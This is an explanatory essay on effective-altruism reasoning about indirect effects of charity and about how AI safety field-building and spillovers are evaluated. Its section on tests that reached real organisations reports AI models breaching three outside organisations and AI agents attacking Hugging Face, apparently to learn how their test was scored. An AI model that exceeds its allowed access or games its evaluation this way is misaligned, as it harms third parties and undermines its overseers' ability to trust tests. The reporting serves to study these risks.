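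Donors might not find many ways to increase growth in poor countries. Ord called attempts to do so the main failure in the history of aid, and contrasted them with the success of health programmes. Karnofsky thought the evidence on growth was inconclusive, because the countries with the most obstacles to growth also tend to attract the most aid. But he agreed that a dollar given to an effective health charity does more good than a dollar added to a poor country's income, and far more than a dollar added to America's. He said his post showed only that such comparisons are less clear than they seem.

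Total output may still matter a lot for effects that don't depend on who gets the money. In *Flow Through Effects Conversation*, Shulman noted that if drug companies sell another billion dollars of medicine, they will spend more on research, and much the same is true of computer chips and farm technology. A donor should therefore measure income gains in dollars if the main goal is faster scientific progress, and in percentages if it is happier people.

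### What could a donor measure instead?

Donors can't wait a thousand years to see whether a donation improved the future, so they need something they can measure now that tends to go with good outcomes later. Chess players similarly try to capture pieces and control the board because they usually can't see as far ahead as checkmate.

Shulman (2013), in *What proxies to use for flow-through effects?*, listed about a dozen candidates. The table gives some of them.

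| Proxy | Why it might mean a better future | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | Large fixed costs, such as asteroid defence, become easier to afford | Dangerous projects become easier to afford too |
| Total population | There are more exceptionally talented people | Extra people may currently add little to output |
| Income per person | It goes with better health, more education and fewer wars | Richer countries may differ in other ways that explain this |
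| Test scores | They predict national growth and may reflect wiser citizens | Years of schooling, which are easier to count, can rise without much learning |
| Life expectancy | People live longer, and older populations are less violent | Older people's moral views may be out of date |
| Technology | It increases wealth and people's abilities | Dangerous inventions also arrive sooner |

The same programme can move these measures in opposite directions. In the earlier example of a population that grows by 10% while workers become no more productive, income per person eventually falls by about 5%, but total output rises by about 4.5%. A health campaign with these effects looks good to a donor who uses total output or population as a proxy and bad to one who uses income per person.

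Shulman warned that raising a proxy may also break its link with the outcomes that matter. Countries with more schooling tend to be richer and more peaceful, but a charity that gets children into classrooms where they learn nothing probably won't make a country either richer or more peaceful. Athey and colleagues' method for predicting later outcomes can fail in the same way, and nobody has data on the distant future to check it against.

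Researchers could try to link particular programmes to Shulman's proxies, much as economists link childhood malaria to adult income. *Five ways to handle flow through effects*, a post on the EA Forum, calls this approach more specific and easier to verify than guesswork. But it would be slow and expensive, and it may be impossible for most of the questions donors care about. In the 2013 call, Christiano's side said he had looked for people modelling these effects and found very few. Wiblin thought a few people should try it for a couple of years, although he expected few concrete recommendations.

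Karnofsky's own experience made him doubtful. He could name only one comparison of this general kind that had changed GiveWell's priorities, the one between helping people in rich countries and in poor ones. He had once favoured education in the United States, but changed his mind after studying statistics on global poverty, visiting poor countries and questioning many people. He said a simple calculation was only part of the reason.

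### Benefits that nobody can foresee

Wiblin suggested on the call that some comparisons might be easy. Bednets make people healthier and perhaps richer, which lets them do more for others, whereas a farmed animal with a better life can't help others in this way. On this view, a donor who cares about the distant future should prefer health charities to animal charities, even if animal charities do more good in the short run.

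Karnofsky agreed that health charities probably have larger indirect effects, but he refused to rule out work on factory farming. He argued that most of the people who did the most for humanity's long-run prospects were trying to do something useful, not to influence the distant future. They did it unusually well and got results they hadn't expected. An animal campaign could also have important effects nobody has thought of yet. He compared the donor to a scientist choosing between several worthwhile problems, who might reasonably pick the one where she has a good idea.

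This reasoning supports funding excellent work in a range of fields, but it doesn't help much to choose between two excellent projects, since either could have unexpected benefits. It also relies on remembered successes. Many other people did useful work unusually well and changed nothing outside their own field, and some useful inventions led to terrible weapons. To know whether good work usually has good unforeseen effects, we would need to look at a fair sample of such work.

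### Does growth make catastrophe more likely?

More capable people can also do more harm. Karnofsky accepted that humanity might have been safer from climate change and nuclear war if it had never developed economically. But he thought faster progress was now safer than slower, because it brings cleaner energy and stronger trade ties between countries.

The case for a long-run benefit is most convincing for threats from nature, because richer and better-educated societies can track asteroids and develop vaccines. But in *Transcript*, a talk on long-run effects, Wiblin (2017) argued that people cause most of the serious risk, perhaps ten to a hundred times as much as nature does. His example was the Soviet Union, which industrialised extremely quickly between the late 1920s and the late 1940s. Millions of people left unproductive farm work, and health and education improved. The same growth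 made Stalin's state far more powerful and allowed it to build nuclear weapons soon after the United States did.

Whether faster growth raises the total risk depends on how the risk arises. Suppose someone has invented a dangerous weapon and, at the normal pace of progress, the world needs 60 years to learn to control it. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% a year, the chance over the whole period is

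1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 26%

Now suppose everything happens 25% faster, so the dangerous period lasts 48 years.

| How faster growth affects the yearly risk | Yearly risk | Risk over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| It has no effect | 0.5% | 21% |
| The risk rises in proportion to growth | 0.63% | 26% |
| The risk rises with the square of growth | 0.78% | 31% |

Wiblin suggested that if the yearly risk depends on how fast the economy grows, slower growth would be better because people would have more time to prepare. In this example, that is true only if the risk rises more than in proportion to growth. If it rises exactly in proportion, faster growth shortens the risky period enough to cancel out the higher yearly risk.

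Most global health charities have little effect on how soon anyone invents a new weapon. The Soviet case is more relevant to them because it shows how growth can help another government acquire an existing technology. On the 2013 call, Shulman cited India and Pakistan as countries that could afford nuclear weapons because of their size, even though many of their people were poor and their politics were relatively unstable. He saw this as a possible reason to focus on raising income per person in poor countries, since richer countries tend to have better institutions and fewer wars. By that argument, a programme that mainly raises incomes would be somewhat safer than one that mainly increases the population.

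Wiblin recommended speeding up the things humanity most needs to have first, such as international cooperation, better forecasting within governments and concern for everyone's welfare. He still thought reducing poverty was probably good for the future, because it improves education and government. But in 2016 it was receiving more than half of effective altruists' donations, which he considered too much given how many other people worked on it and how uncertain its long-run effects were. *Are GiveWell top charities too speculative*, another EA Forum post, is more sceptical about bednets. It slightly favours the view that their long-run effects are good, but it warns of optimism bias and says the effects could also be very bad, which makes bednets another case of cluelessness.

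### When one charity seems best at everything

A donor who has supported bednets for years may come to believe that the distant future matters most, and then conclude that bednets are also the best way to improve it. Effective altruists call this kind of conclusion "suspicious convergence". The conclusion could be true, but it is unlikely, and the donor has an obvious motive for believing it.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a donor scores 100 charities on how many lives they save now and on how much they improve the distant future, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. The best charity at saving lives would typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average on that measure. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.5, its expected score for the future is 1.25 standard deviations above average, which would rank about eleventh. Even if the correlation is 0.9, its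 expected score would rank about second.

So it is unsurprising to claim that bednets also help the future, but the claim that they are the best way to help it needs separate evidence. A donor who now values health programmes mainly for their long-run effects should start comparing programmes and countries on those effects. If she still picks exactly the same ones for the same reasons, the argument about the future probably isn't guiding her.

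Karnofsky's suggestion that bednets might be the best way to promote women's education is open to the same suspicion. Beckstead thought it was possible, but rare, for an indirect approach to be the best way to reach a narrow goal. This could happen if the direct approach didn't work, or if another donor would fund it anyway and would waste the money if someone else funded it first. He found it more plausible that an indirect approach could be better for a goal as broad as making the future go well.

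Karnofsky didn't use the argument to defend GiveWell's existing choices. Two months earlier, in *Update on GiveWell's Plans for 2013*, Karnofsky (2013) had written that the best opportunities probably lay outside GiveWell's traditional work on proven health and poverty programmes. GiveWell had done a great deal of extra research on those programmes in 2012, and the only change it made to its top charities was to add GiveDirectly, a new organisation. He planned to put more research time into GiveWell Labs, a project exploring other causes, than into the traditional work. About 70% of the followers GiveWell surveyed were open to at least one of the most controversial areas, political advocacy and global catastrophic risks.

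Coefficient Giving, which began as GiveWell Labs and was later called Open Philanthropy, now funds economic growth and the reduction of catastrophic risks separately, so it doesn't need to find a single project that is best for both. Suppose one charity does 10 units of good for people today and 1 for the distant future per dollar, a second does 0 and 10, and a third does 5 and 4. A donor who splits her money equally between the first two does an average of 5 units of good per dollar for people today and 5.5 for the distant future, which is better than giving it all to the third. A charity that helps both present and future people is worth choosing only if it does more good than splitting the same money between charities that specialize in one or the other.

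## How are the benefits of AI safety field-building estimated?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Donors gave about $9 million for it in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, while in 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, expects Coefficient Giving's grants to pass $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving itself expects to give about $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together, so the AI share may be somewhat lower.

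Much of this money goes to field-building, which means recruiting, training or connecting people to work on a problem. One Coefficient Giving team that now works mostly on AI field-building gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its grants pay for online courses, student groups, workshops and fellowships. One of the largest fellowships is MATS, which pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 research mentors in each cohort.

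### From a grant to a lower risk

The usual argument for field-building is that it multiplies a person's effort. If you spend a few weeks persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life, you almost double what you would have achieved alone. This assumes your friend would otherwise have done something less useful.

The direct effect of a field-building grant is the training it funds. The grant lowers the risk from AI only if a trainee then changes career and does useful research or policy work, and an AI company or a government acts on that work.

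*The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), a post by a grantmaker on the Coefficient Giving team, includes the story of Adam, who joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety students. At a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Adam then applied to the MATS fellowship, spent it at Redwood and has worked there since. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups after a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, in July 2026. This chain of events is unusually complete, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's systems became safer as a result, or that Redwood would have struggled without Adam.

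Errors multiply along the chain. Suppose a programme trains 100 people, 10% of them change career, 30% of those produce something useful, and companies or governments adopt 10% of the useful work. The expected result is

100 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.3

adopted pieces of work. If each percentage is really half as large, the result falls to an eighth of that. Nobody has run a trial that follows participants to the end of the chain, and most of the links would score close to zero for evidence on GiveWell's scoring sheet.

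### Counting research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published the most detailed attempt so far to compare field-building programmes. CAIS estimated the programmes' effects on research but not on risk, because estimating risk reduction would have required much stronger assumptions. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

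The model adds up each participant's expected research over the next 60 years:

Q = s × a × ∫ h × v × p × d × k dt

Here s is how much the person's role counts relative to a scientist's, and a is their ability. The other terms change over time: h is the share of a full working year spent on research, v is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity relative to the person's peak, d is a discount for later research, and k is the probability that the person still works in AI. The programme's benefit is its participants' total Q minus what that total would have been without the programme.

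The simplest example in the model is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starts research in two years and continues until year 60. The programme leads them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. It therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 in total.

The next table changes the example one step at a time. The 20% discount is the model's default, and the last two rows are illustrations.

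| Assumption | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Simple example | 11.6 | 58 |
| Research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay | 0.57 | 2.9 |
| The students' topic is also ten times as relevant | 5.7 | 29 |
| Half of them would have worked on it anyway | 2.9 | 14 |

CAIS applied the same method to real programmes. The table below combines its results for students and professionals. For comparison, the last two rows show hypothetical grants that pay a researcher directly.

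| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Contest to detect hidden behaviour planted in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
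| Workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

One scientist can produce 84 QARYs in a single year because the model assumes the scientist is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these factors gives 100 QARYs, which discounting reduces to 84.

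The result for the social event, about 6,000 times as much benefit per dollar as the Atlas Fellowship, is hard to believe. With roughly 310 people attending, each would have to add about half a QARY because of one party. The modellers' rough attendance estimate included people who stayed only slightly more than five minutes. A reader who went through the code found that the benefit came from assuming the event made the average guest's research about 25% more relevant to safety. Even a small change in relevance produces a huge total when it is applied to hundreds of researchers for decades.

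The estimate for undergraduate stipends also changed a lot as the modellers added detail. It started at 560 QARYs per $1 million and rose to 2,600 once they included the students' chances of getting various research jobs, partly because they counted one professor as ten scientists. Including ability and relevance raised it to 18,000. Accounting for productivity, people leaving AI and the discount for later research then lowered it to 340.

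### Where the inputs came from

CAIS surveyed people who ran field-building programmes and combined their answers with its own staff's views. But *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says that most of the assumptions came second-hand, "following a short moment of thought". The Atlas Fellowship's organisers were too busy to discuss the assumptions about their programme. Readers asked how the modellers had estimated ability, and which inputs came from evidence such as participant surveys rather than from CAIS's opinions. One reader looked in the published code for the hypothetical scientist's tenfold ability and couldn't find it.

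Relevance is the most disputed input. CAIS acknowledged that two reasonable people could disagree about it enough to change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold. Programmes differ in which topics they promote and in how much they change what people work on, so a ranking of programmes partly reflects CAIS's opinions about research. A disagreement about the relevance of a topic that every programme promotes equally would not change the ranking.

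The measure also gives no value to policy work. A course that helps a civil servant write a good law counts for zero QARYs, so a donor who relied on the measure would never fund such a course.

The exercise still has some use despite these weaknesses. Someone who rejects the 25% increase in relevance can replace it and see how the results change, which isn't possible with an unexplained judgement. The modellers called the results a starting point for discussion and didn't recommend spending only on socials.

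### What funders and programmes report now

Coefficient Giving estimates the benefits of field-building partly by asking people what influenced them. In 2020 and 2023, it surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In the second survey, 329 people named, without being prompted, the four most important influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the Coefficient Giving team was funding. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and a series of effective altruism conferences (12%).

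The survey is decent evidence that such programmes matter to people who end up in the field, but weak evidence of the programmes' success rate, because it left out most people who attended one and then did something else. The 82 people who credited a university group might be 8% of all members or 0.4%, depending on whether there were 1,000 members or 20,000. The post doesn't rigorously compare field-building with funding research directly, and its author says she relies on intuition for that. According to a co-director of MATS, Coefficient Giving has also carried out several detailed internal assessments of MATS, but it hasn't published them.

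Most programmes publish the share of graduates who later work in AI safety. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of MATS's early cohorts. Seventy-two alumni (46%) replied, and 78% of them said they were working on making AI systems safe. The true share among all alumni surveyed would be 36% if none of those who didn't reply were doing such work, and 90% if all of them were.

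A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has 123 responses. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply. The analysis is also inconsistent. Its table puts the share of respondents at AI safety organisations between 83% and 100% in every cohort, while its written summary gives 50% to 80% or more. According to the summary, alumni mainly credited connections and a stronger CV, but improved skills received the most mentions (32), ahead of a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24).

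Other programmes publish less about their results. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses and has raised $35 million, says that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months. It doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. LASR Labs, a research programme with 12 to 16 participants at a time, reports only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a policy fellowship, reports 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations.

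In 2026, an evaluation specialist checked 17 programmes, including these four. She found that only two published their survey response rates, only one published its full cost per outcome, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. After she published her findings, ML4Good, which runs intensive courses and wasn't among the 17, released an assessment with a response rate and a cost per outcome.

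The missing data also matter to people deciding whether to leave their jobs. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* argues that nobody can tell whether such advice does good without data on success rates and candidate quality, neither of which is available. Someone who takes unpaid leave to retrain and then finds no job bears a cost that programme budgets don't include.

### Would they have done it anyway?

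A graduate who gets a job in AI safety adds to the field only if two things are true. They wouldn't have got there without the programme, and the employer wouldn't have hired someone equally good instead. Let q be the chance that the graduate would have entered the field anyway, and let c be the runner-up's value in the job as a share of the graduate's. The gain from each placement, as a share of a full career, is

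(1 − q) × (1 − c)

Suppose a program places 100 graduates in AI safety jobs. If half would have entered the field anyway and the runner-up for each job is typically 80% as good, the program adds the equivalent of 10 careers. The gain is larger if the runner-up finds other useful safety work, or if the job would have stayed empty.

Employers' accounts suggest that c varies a lot between jobs. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations hire extremely selectively, and that AI automation is raising the standard they expect. The best candidates may therefore be hard to replace. But Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent shortages, thinks it is short of senior mentors and experienced managers. She estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 alone, so an ordinary junior researcher may have many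 substitutes.

Programmes have tried to estimate q by asking participants. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the fellowship. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean a 10% chance. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, says that Apollo Research, the research organisation he founded, "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He is well placed to judge, though he can't observe what he would have done that year without it. On the other hand, about 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were already determined to do this kind of work.

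A better method is to compare people who barely got into a programme with people who barely missed. If selectors can't reliably tell the two groups apart, later differences between them are probably due to the programme. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, made about 120 offers and put about 63 other people on a waiting list. MATS (2026) found that application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort, so people just above and just below the cutoff are probably quite similar.

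No programme among the 17 has published such a comparison. It would take fairly little work, because the programmes already keep applicants' scores and a researcher can find most people's current jobs online. The main difficulty is sample size. With 63 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 25 percentage points in the share who work in AI safety. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 400 people in each group, so researchers would have to combine data from several programmes or cohorts.

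The comparison would also tend to understate the benefit. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the 2,200 applicants had applied before. If a quarter of the people who narrowly missed one cohort got into a later one and gained as much from it, the measured effect would be about a quarter too small. Others would join a different fellowship, and for them the study would compare MATS with that fellowship rather than with no fellowship.

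A near-miss comparison would also measure the effect only on borderline applicants, who may not matter most. An ML4Good organiser expects the best three of 15 participants to achieve more than the other 12 combined. The evaluation specialist replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, and the comparison wouldn't show how much the programme helps the best applicants. A funder could use it to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not to judge whether the whole programme is worthwhile.

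Random assignment among strong applicants would be more convincing. MATS's co-director objects that mentors are unpaid and choose their own fellows, and that giving good mentors weaker fellows would waste the mentors' scarce time. These objections don't apply to looking up what happened to people on past waiting lists.

### One career, several programmes

Even if the estimate for each programme were perfect, a funder who added them up could count the same person's work several times. Catherine, another person in the Coefficient Giving grantmaker's post, found 80,000 Hours before university and then joined the effective altruism group at Oxford. Someone from the group told her to apply for the ERA fellowship, and she later completed another fellowship at GovAI, a research centre for AI policy. All four organisations could reasonably include her in their results.

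Suppose each of the four spent $10,000 on her, and she would have given up if any one of them had been missing. Each can truthfully report a new career for $10,000, but together they spent $40,000 to produce one. A funder that supports all four and adds up their reports would think it had paid for four careers.

Evaluators can also give programs too little credit. Suppose someone took two courses, either of which would have been enough to bring them into the field. They would still have joined if one of the courses hadn't existed, so a careful evaluator would give each course zero credit. If the funder then closed both, the field would lose similar people in the future.

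Dividing the credit equally gives the correct total, but a funder deciding which programme to cut needs to know what each one adds when the others already exist. Coefficient Giving's 60% figure includes each respondent only once, however many programmes they named. Adding the separate shares for each programme would count some people several times.

Programmes already have some of the data needed to study how much their participants overlap. MATS asks applicants which courses and programmes they have taken, according to its *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. Kairos, which supports student groups, is building a shared database of participants who agree to be included. A researcher could use the database to follow one person through several programmes and count that person only once.

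### How soon must the research arrive?

If AI advances quickly, research that arrives in ten years may be too late to help. CAIS's 20% discount partly accounts for this, although CAIS justified it mainly on the grounds that early researchers have more influence on a small field. The table shows how many years of research a full-time scientist's career is worth under that discount and under two fixed deadlines. The figures are for a scientist of average ability and constant productivity, doing work of ordinary relevance.

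| When the person starts research | 20% discount, no deadline | Ten-year deadline, no discount | Five-year deadline, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4.5 | 10 | 5 |
| In two years | 2.9 | 8 | 3 |
| In six years, after a PhD | 1.2 | 4 | 0 |

With a five-year deadline, a programme for high-school students has almost no research value, while a fellowship for people who can start research now keeps most of its value. The ten undergraduates in CAIS's simple example would produce 0.6 QARYs instead of 11.6.

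A short deadline also makes speed more valuable. MATS says its main aim is to get talented people into the field faster, not only to recruit people who would never have joined. Bringing a scientist in six months early adds half a year of research, which is one-eightieth of a forty-year career but a tenth of the work they could do before a deadline five years away.

Other researchers think the most useful safety work can't be done until there are more advanced AI systems to study. If research becomes 20% more valuable with each year of delay, a year of research today is worth 0.23 years of research done eight years from now. Under CAIS's discount, it is worth about six years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 26, which is enough to reverse a choice between a student group and a workshop for professionals.

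Deadlines also limit evaluation. MATS's co-director says that its most important results, such as new organisations and senior appointments, usually appear 6 to 18 months after a fellowship ends. Waiting 18 months to learn whether a new cohort succeeded would use up almost a third of a five-year window. Programmes could immediately check on the people they accepted and narrowly rejected in 2024.

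## Can AI safety grants do harm through their indirect effects?

AI safety grants may do harm if the work they fund contributes to capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. Such a contribution is called a capabilities spillover. For example, some graduates of an AI safety fellowship may go on to do capabilities research. Safety grants can also lend credibility to a developer, help people start companies that speed up AI, or pay for tests that go wrong.

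### Open Philanthropy's partnership with OpenAI

In 2017 OpenAI was a small non-profit that spent most of its effort on advancing AI technology. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains why the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, gave it $30 million over three years. The funder cared less about the money than about access to OpenAI. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversaw its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

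Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on safety. OpenAI has become one of the most important developers, so any harm the grant did would also matter more. Support from a funder known for worrying about AI risk may have reassured the public and helped OpenAI recruit researchers with the same worries. The grant page also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the funder and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

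OpenAI had other large sources of money, so it would probably have grown without this grant. That limits both the good and the harm the $30 million itself could have done. The grant's effects on OpenAI's decisions and reputation are much harder to trace. Open Philanthropy planned to ask after three years whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, but nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done with someone else in Karnofsky's board seat. He left the board in 2021. Two years later the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within a week. Board seats may therefore give a funder less control than they seem to.

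### Training models on human feedback

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to early 2021, largely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. He meant it as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

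He defended the work in an early 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't study how human supervision fails until someone has built the basic version, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it became profitable. He also argued that withholding a useful technique might slow progress only for a while and lead to a more sudden jump later. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

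Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. When the two compared numbers, they found that they disagreed less about ChatGPT than it had seemed, and more about RLHF.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
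| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small | At least half |

Two OpenAI models provide some evidence about the second row. OpenAI trained one to imitate answers that people had rated highly and the other with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF model was only modestly better. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, and a commenter who had tried the imitation model found ChatGPT far better at conversation. Habryka also pointed to Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which outsiders guessed had been trained without RLHF, though others blamed its behavior on poor training data.

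Another critic posed a dilemma. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that most research matters by making things happen sooner. Suppose the work brought RLHF forward by t years, and each extra year with RLHF does b units of good and k units of harm. The net effect is

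t × (b − k)

If companies would soon have developed RLHF themselves, t is small, which reduces the good and the harm in the same proportion. Whether the net effect is good or bad depends only on whether b is larger than k. The argument that someone would have done it anyway is therefore equally weak as a defence of research that does net harm and as a criticism of research that does net good.

Christiano thought his critics would have done better to argue that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models in the first place. That criticism applies to fellowships too, if their graduates join teams that build more capable models. Surveys may not show how many do, because many graduates never reply. Job titles can also mislead, since a safety researcher at an AI company may improve its product.

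### When safety research measures capability

A funder who wants to avoid capabilities spillovers has to tell safety research from capabilities research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether standard AI safety tests can make this distinction. They combined the results of 12 tests of general ability into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. Then they measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their capability ranking.

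| What a model needs to do to score well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognise what is ethical | 82% |
| Avoid repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| Give the replies that people prefer | 79% |
| Resist attempts to trick it into harmful behaviour | −28% to −43% |
| Avoid telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lack knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

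Ordinary capability tests correlate with each other at about 68% on average, so the safety tests in the first three rows are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues found this problem in around half of the safety tests they examined. A developer can raise its score on such a test just by building a larger model, and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues warn that grant applicants have a similar incentive to describe capabilities research as safety research.

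A high correlation may mean that companies will solve the problem anyway as their models improve, in which case a safety grant is wasted but harmless. The correlation doesn't show that the grant makes models more capable. Problems with negative correlations are a better guide to where safety work adds something, because they get worse as models become more capable.

The results also complicate the estimates of research years from the Center for AI Safety, where most of the *Safetywashing* team worked. Those estimates use adversarial robustness as the standard topic. On older robustness tests, which use misleading or altered text, success correlated with capability at 46% to 82%. On newer tests of deliberate trickery, the correlation was negative. Two researchers could therefore each do a year of work on "adversarial robustness" and have very different effects on safety.

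More recent studies show that the correlation also depends on how researchers calculate the safety score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one test, models judged whether records of an AI agent's actions were unsafe. Accuracy averaged across safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, but accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. The test's headline score is also easy to game, because answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.69, a higher score than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

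Tests of what models tend to do may be less tied to capability than tests of what they know. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between general ability and avoiding dangerous behaviour. But a low correlation doesn't make a test good. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 tests and found that those labelled with the same safety concept often rank models differently, though this may be because safety has many separate parts.

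A grantmaker could ask applicants to show that their method makes a model safer without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers, who have abandoned similar rules before, would keep to this one. They would prefer tests that a developer can't pass simply by building a more capable model.

### From Epoch to Mechanize

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, received money from Open Philanthropy and recruited staff through the EA Forum. In April 2025, three of its researchers, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Fortune covered the backlash in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* (Dyos, 2025). Mechanize sells simulated tasks to AI developers. A model attempts a task and learns from the grade it receives, according to the jobs site Welcome to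 the Jungle.

Critics objected that donors worried about AI risk had helped the founders build their skills and reputations. One critic feared a repeat of Anthropic, another AI developer founded by people with ties to effective altruism. People in the movement disagree about whether Anthropic has made AI safer or more dangerous.

Defenders replied that Epoch had always studied AI without taking a position on safety, and that Mechanize's founders had openly questioned the usual arguments about AI risk. The founders expect automation to make people much richer and consider faster progress a benefit. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said he had become more sceptical of AI risk and on balance favoured faster development, although he worried about a few people gaining too much power. He pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of rapid AI progress, rely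 heavily on Epoch's research. A donor who counts Mechanize as a harm of funding Epoch should also count the value of that research.

Donors might avoid such cases by funding only groups whose staff share their views, but a research group that can't hire sceptics is less likely to notice if the risk is smaller than donors think. Another commenter suggested that a group whose views change might owe donors a refund of unspent money. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, and opinions about AI can change a lot in that time.

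### Tests that reached real organisations

Developers test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks so that they can add safeguards. In 2026 some of these tests did real damage. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic had set up several tests wrongly and that its models broke into three outside organisations. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how OpenAI was scoring their test.

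The developers ran these tests themselves, so safety grants weren't directly responsible. The accidents revealed dangerous behaviour that outside researchers could then study, but they also made testing harder, at least for a while. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). A fellowship poses little risk of this kind unless its fellows test powerful models that can reach other people's computers.

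### Is alignment good for animals?

An AI system that does what people want might build larger factory farms, because most people want cheap meat. It might also invent something they prefer to meat. This resembles the meat-eater problem, but here the effect on animals could easily be positive.

A published cost-effectiveness model puts the chance that an aligned AI would be good for animals at 70%. Its author gives two reasons. An AI system that reliably follows human values might extend our compassion to other species, and it might replace wild habitats, along with the suffering in them, when it puts the land to other uses. If a good outcome for animals is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −b, the expected value of an aligned AI for animals is

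0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × b

The author assumes that b is between 0.01 and 0.1, because an AI system that deliberately made animals' lives go well could do far more good than one that ignored them would do harm. The expected value is then about 0.7, and it becomes negative if b is above 2.3. The author accepts that someone could reasonably set b at 100 or more if they thought people might spread wild animals and their suffering to other planets. At 100, the expected value would be about −29.

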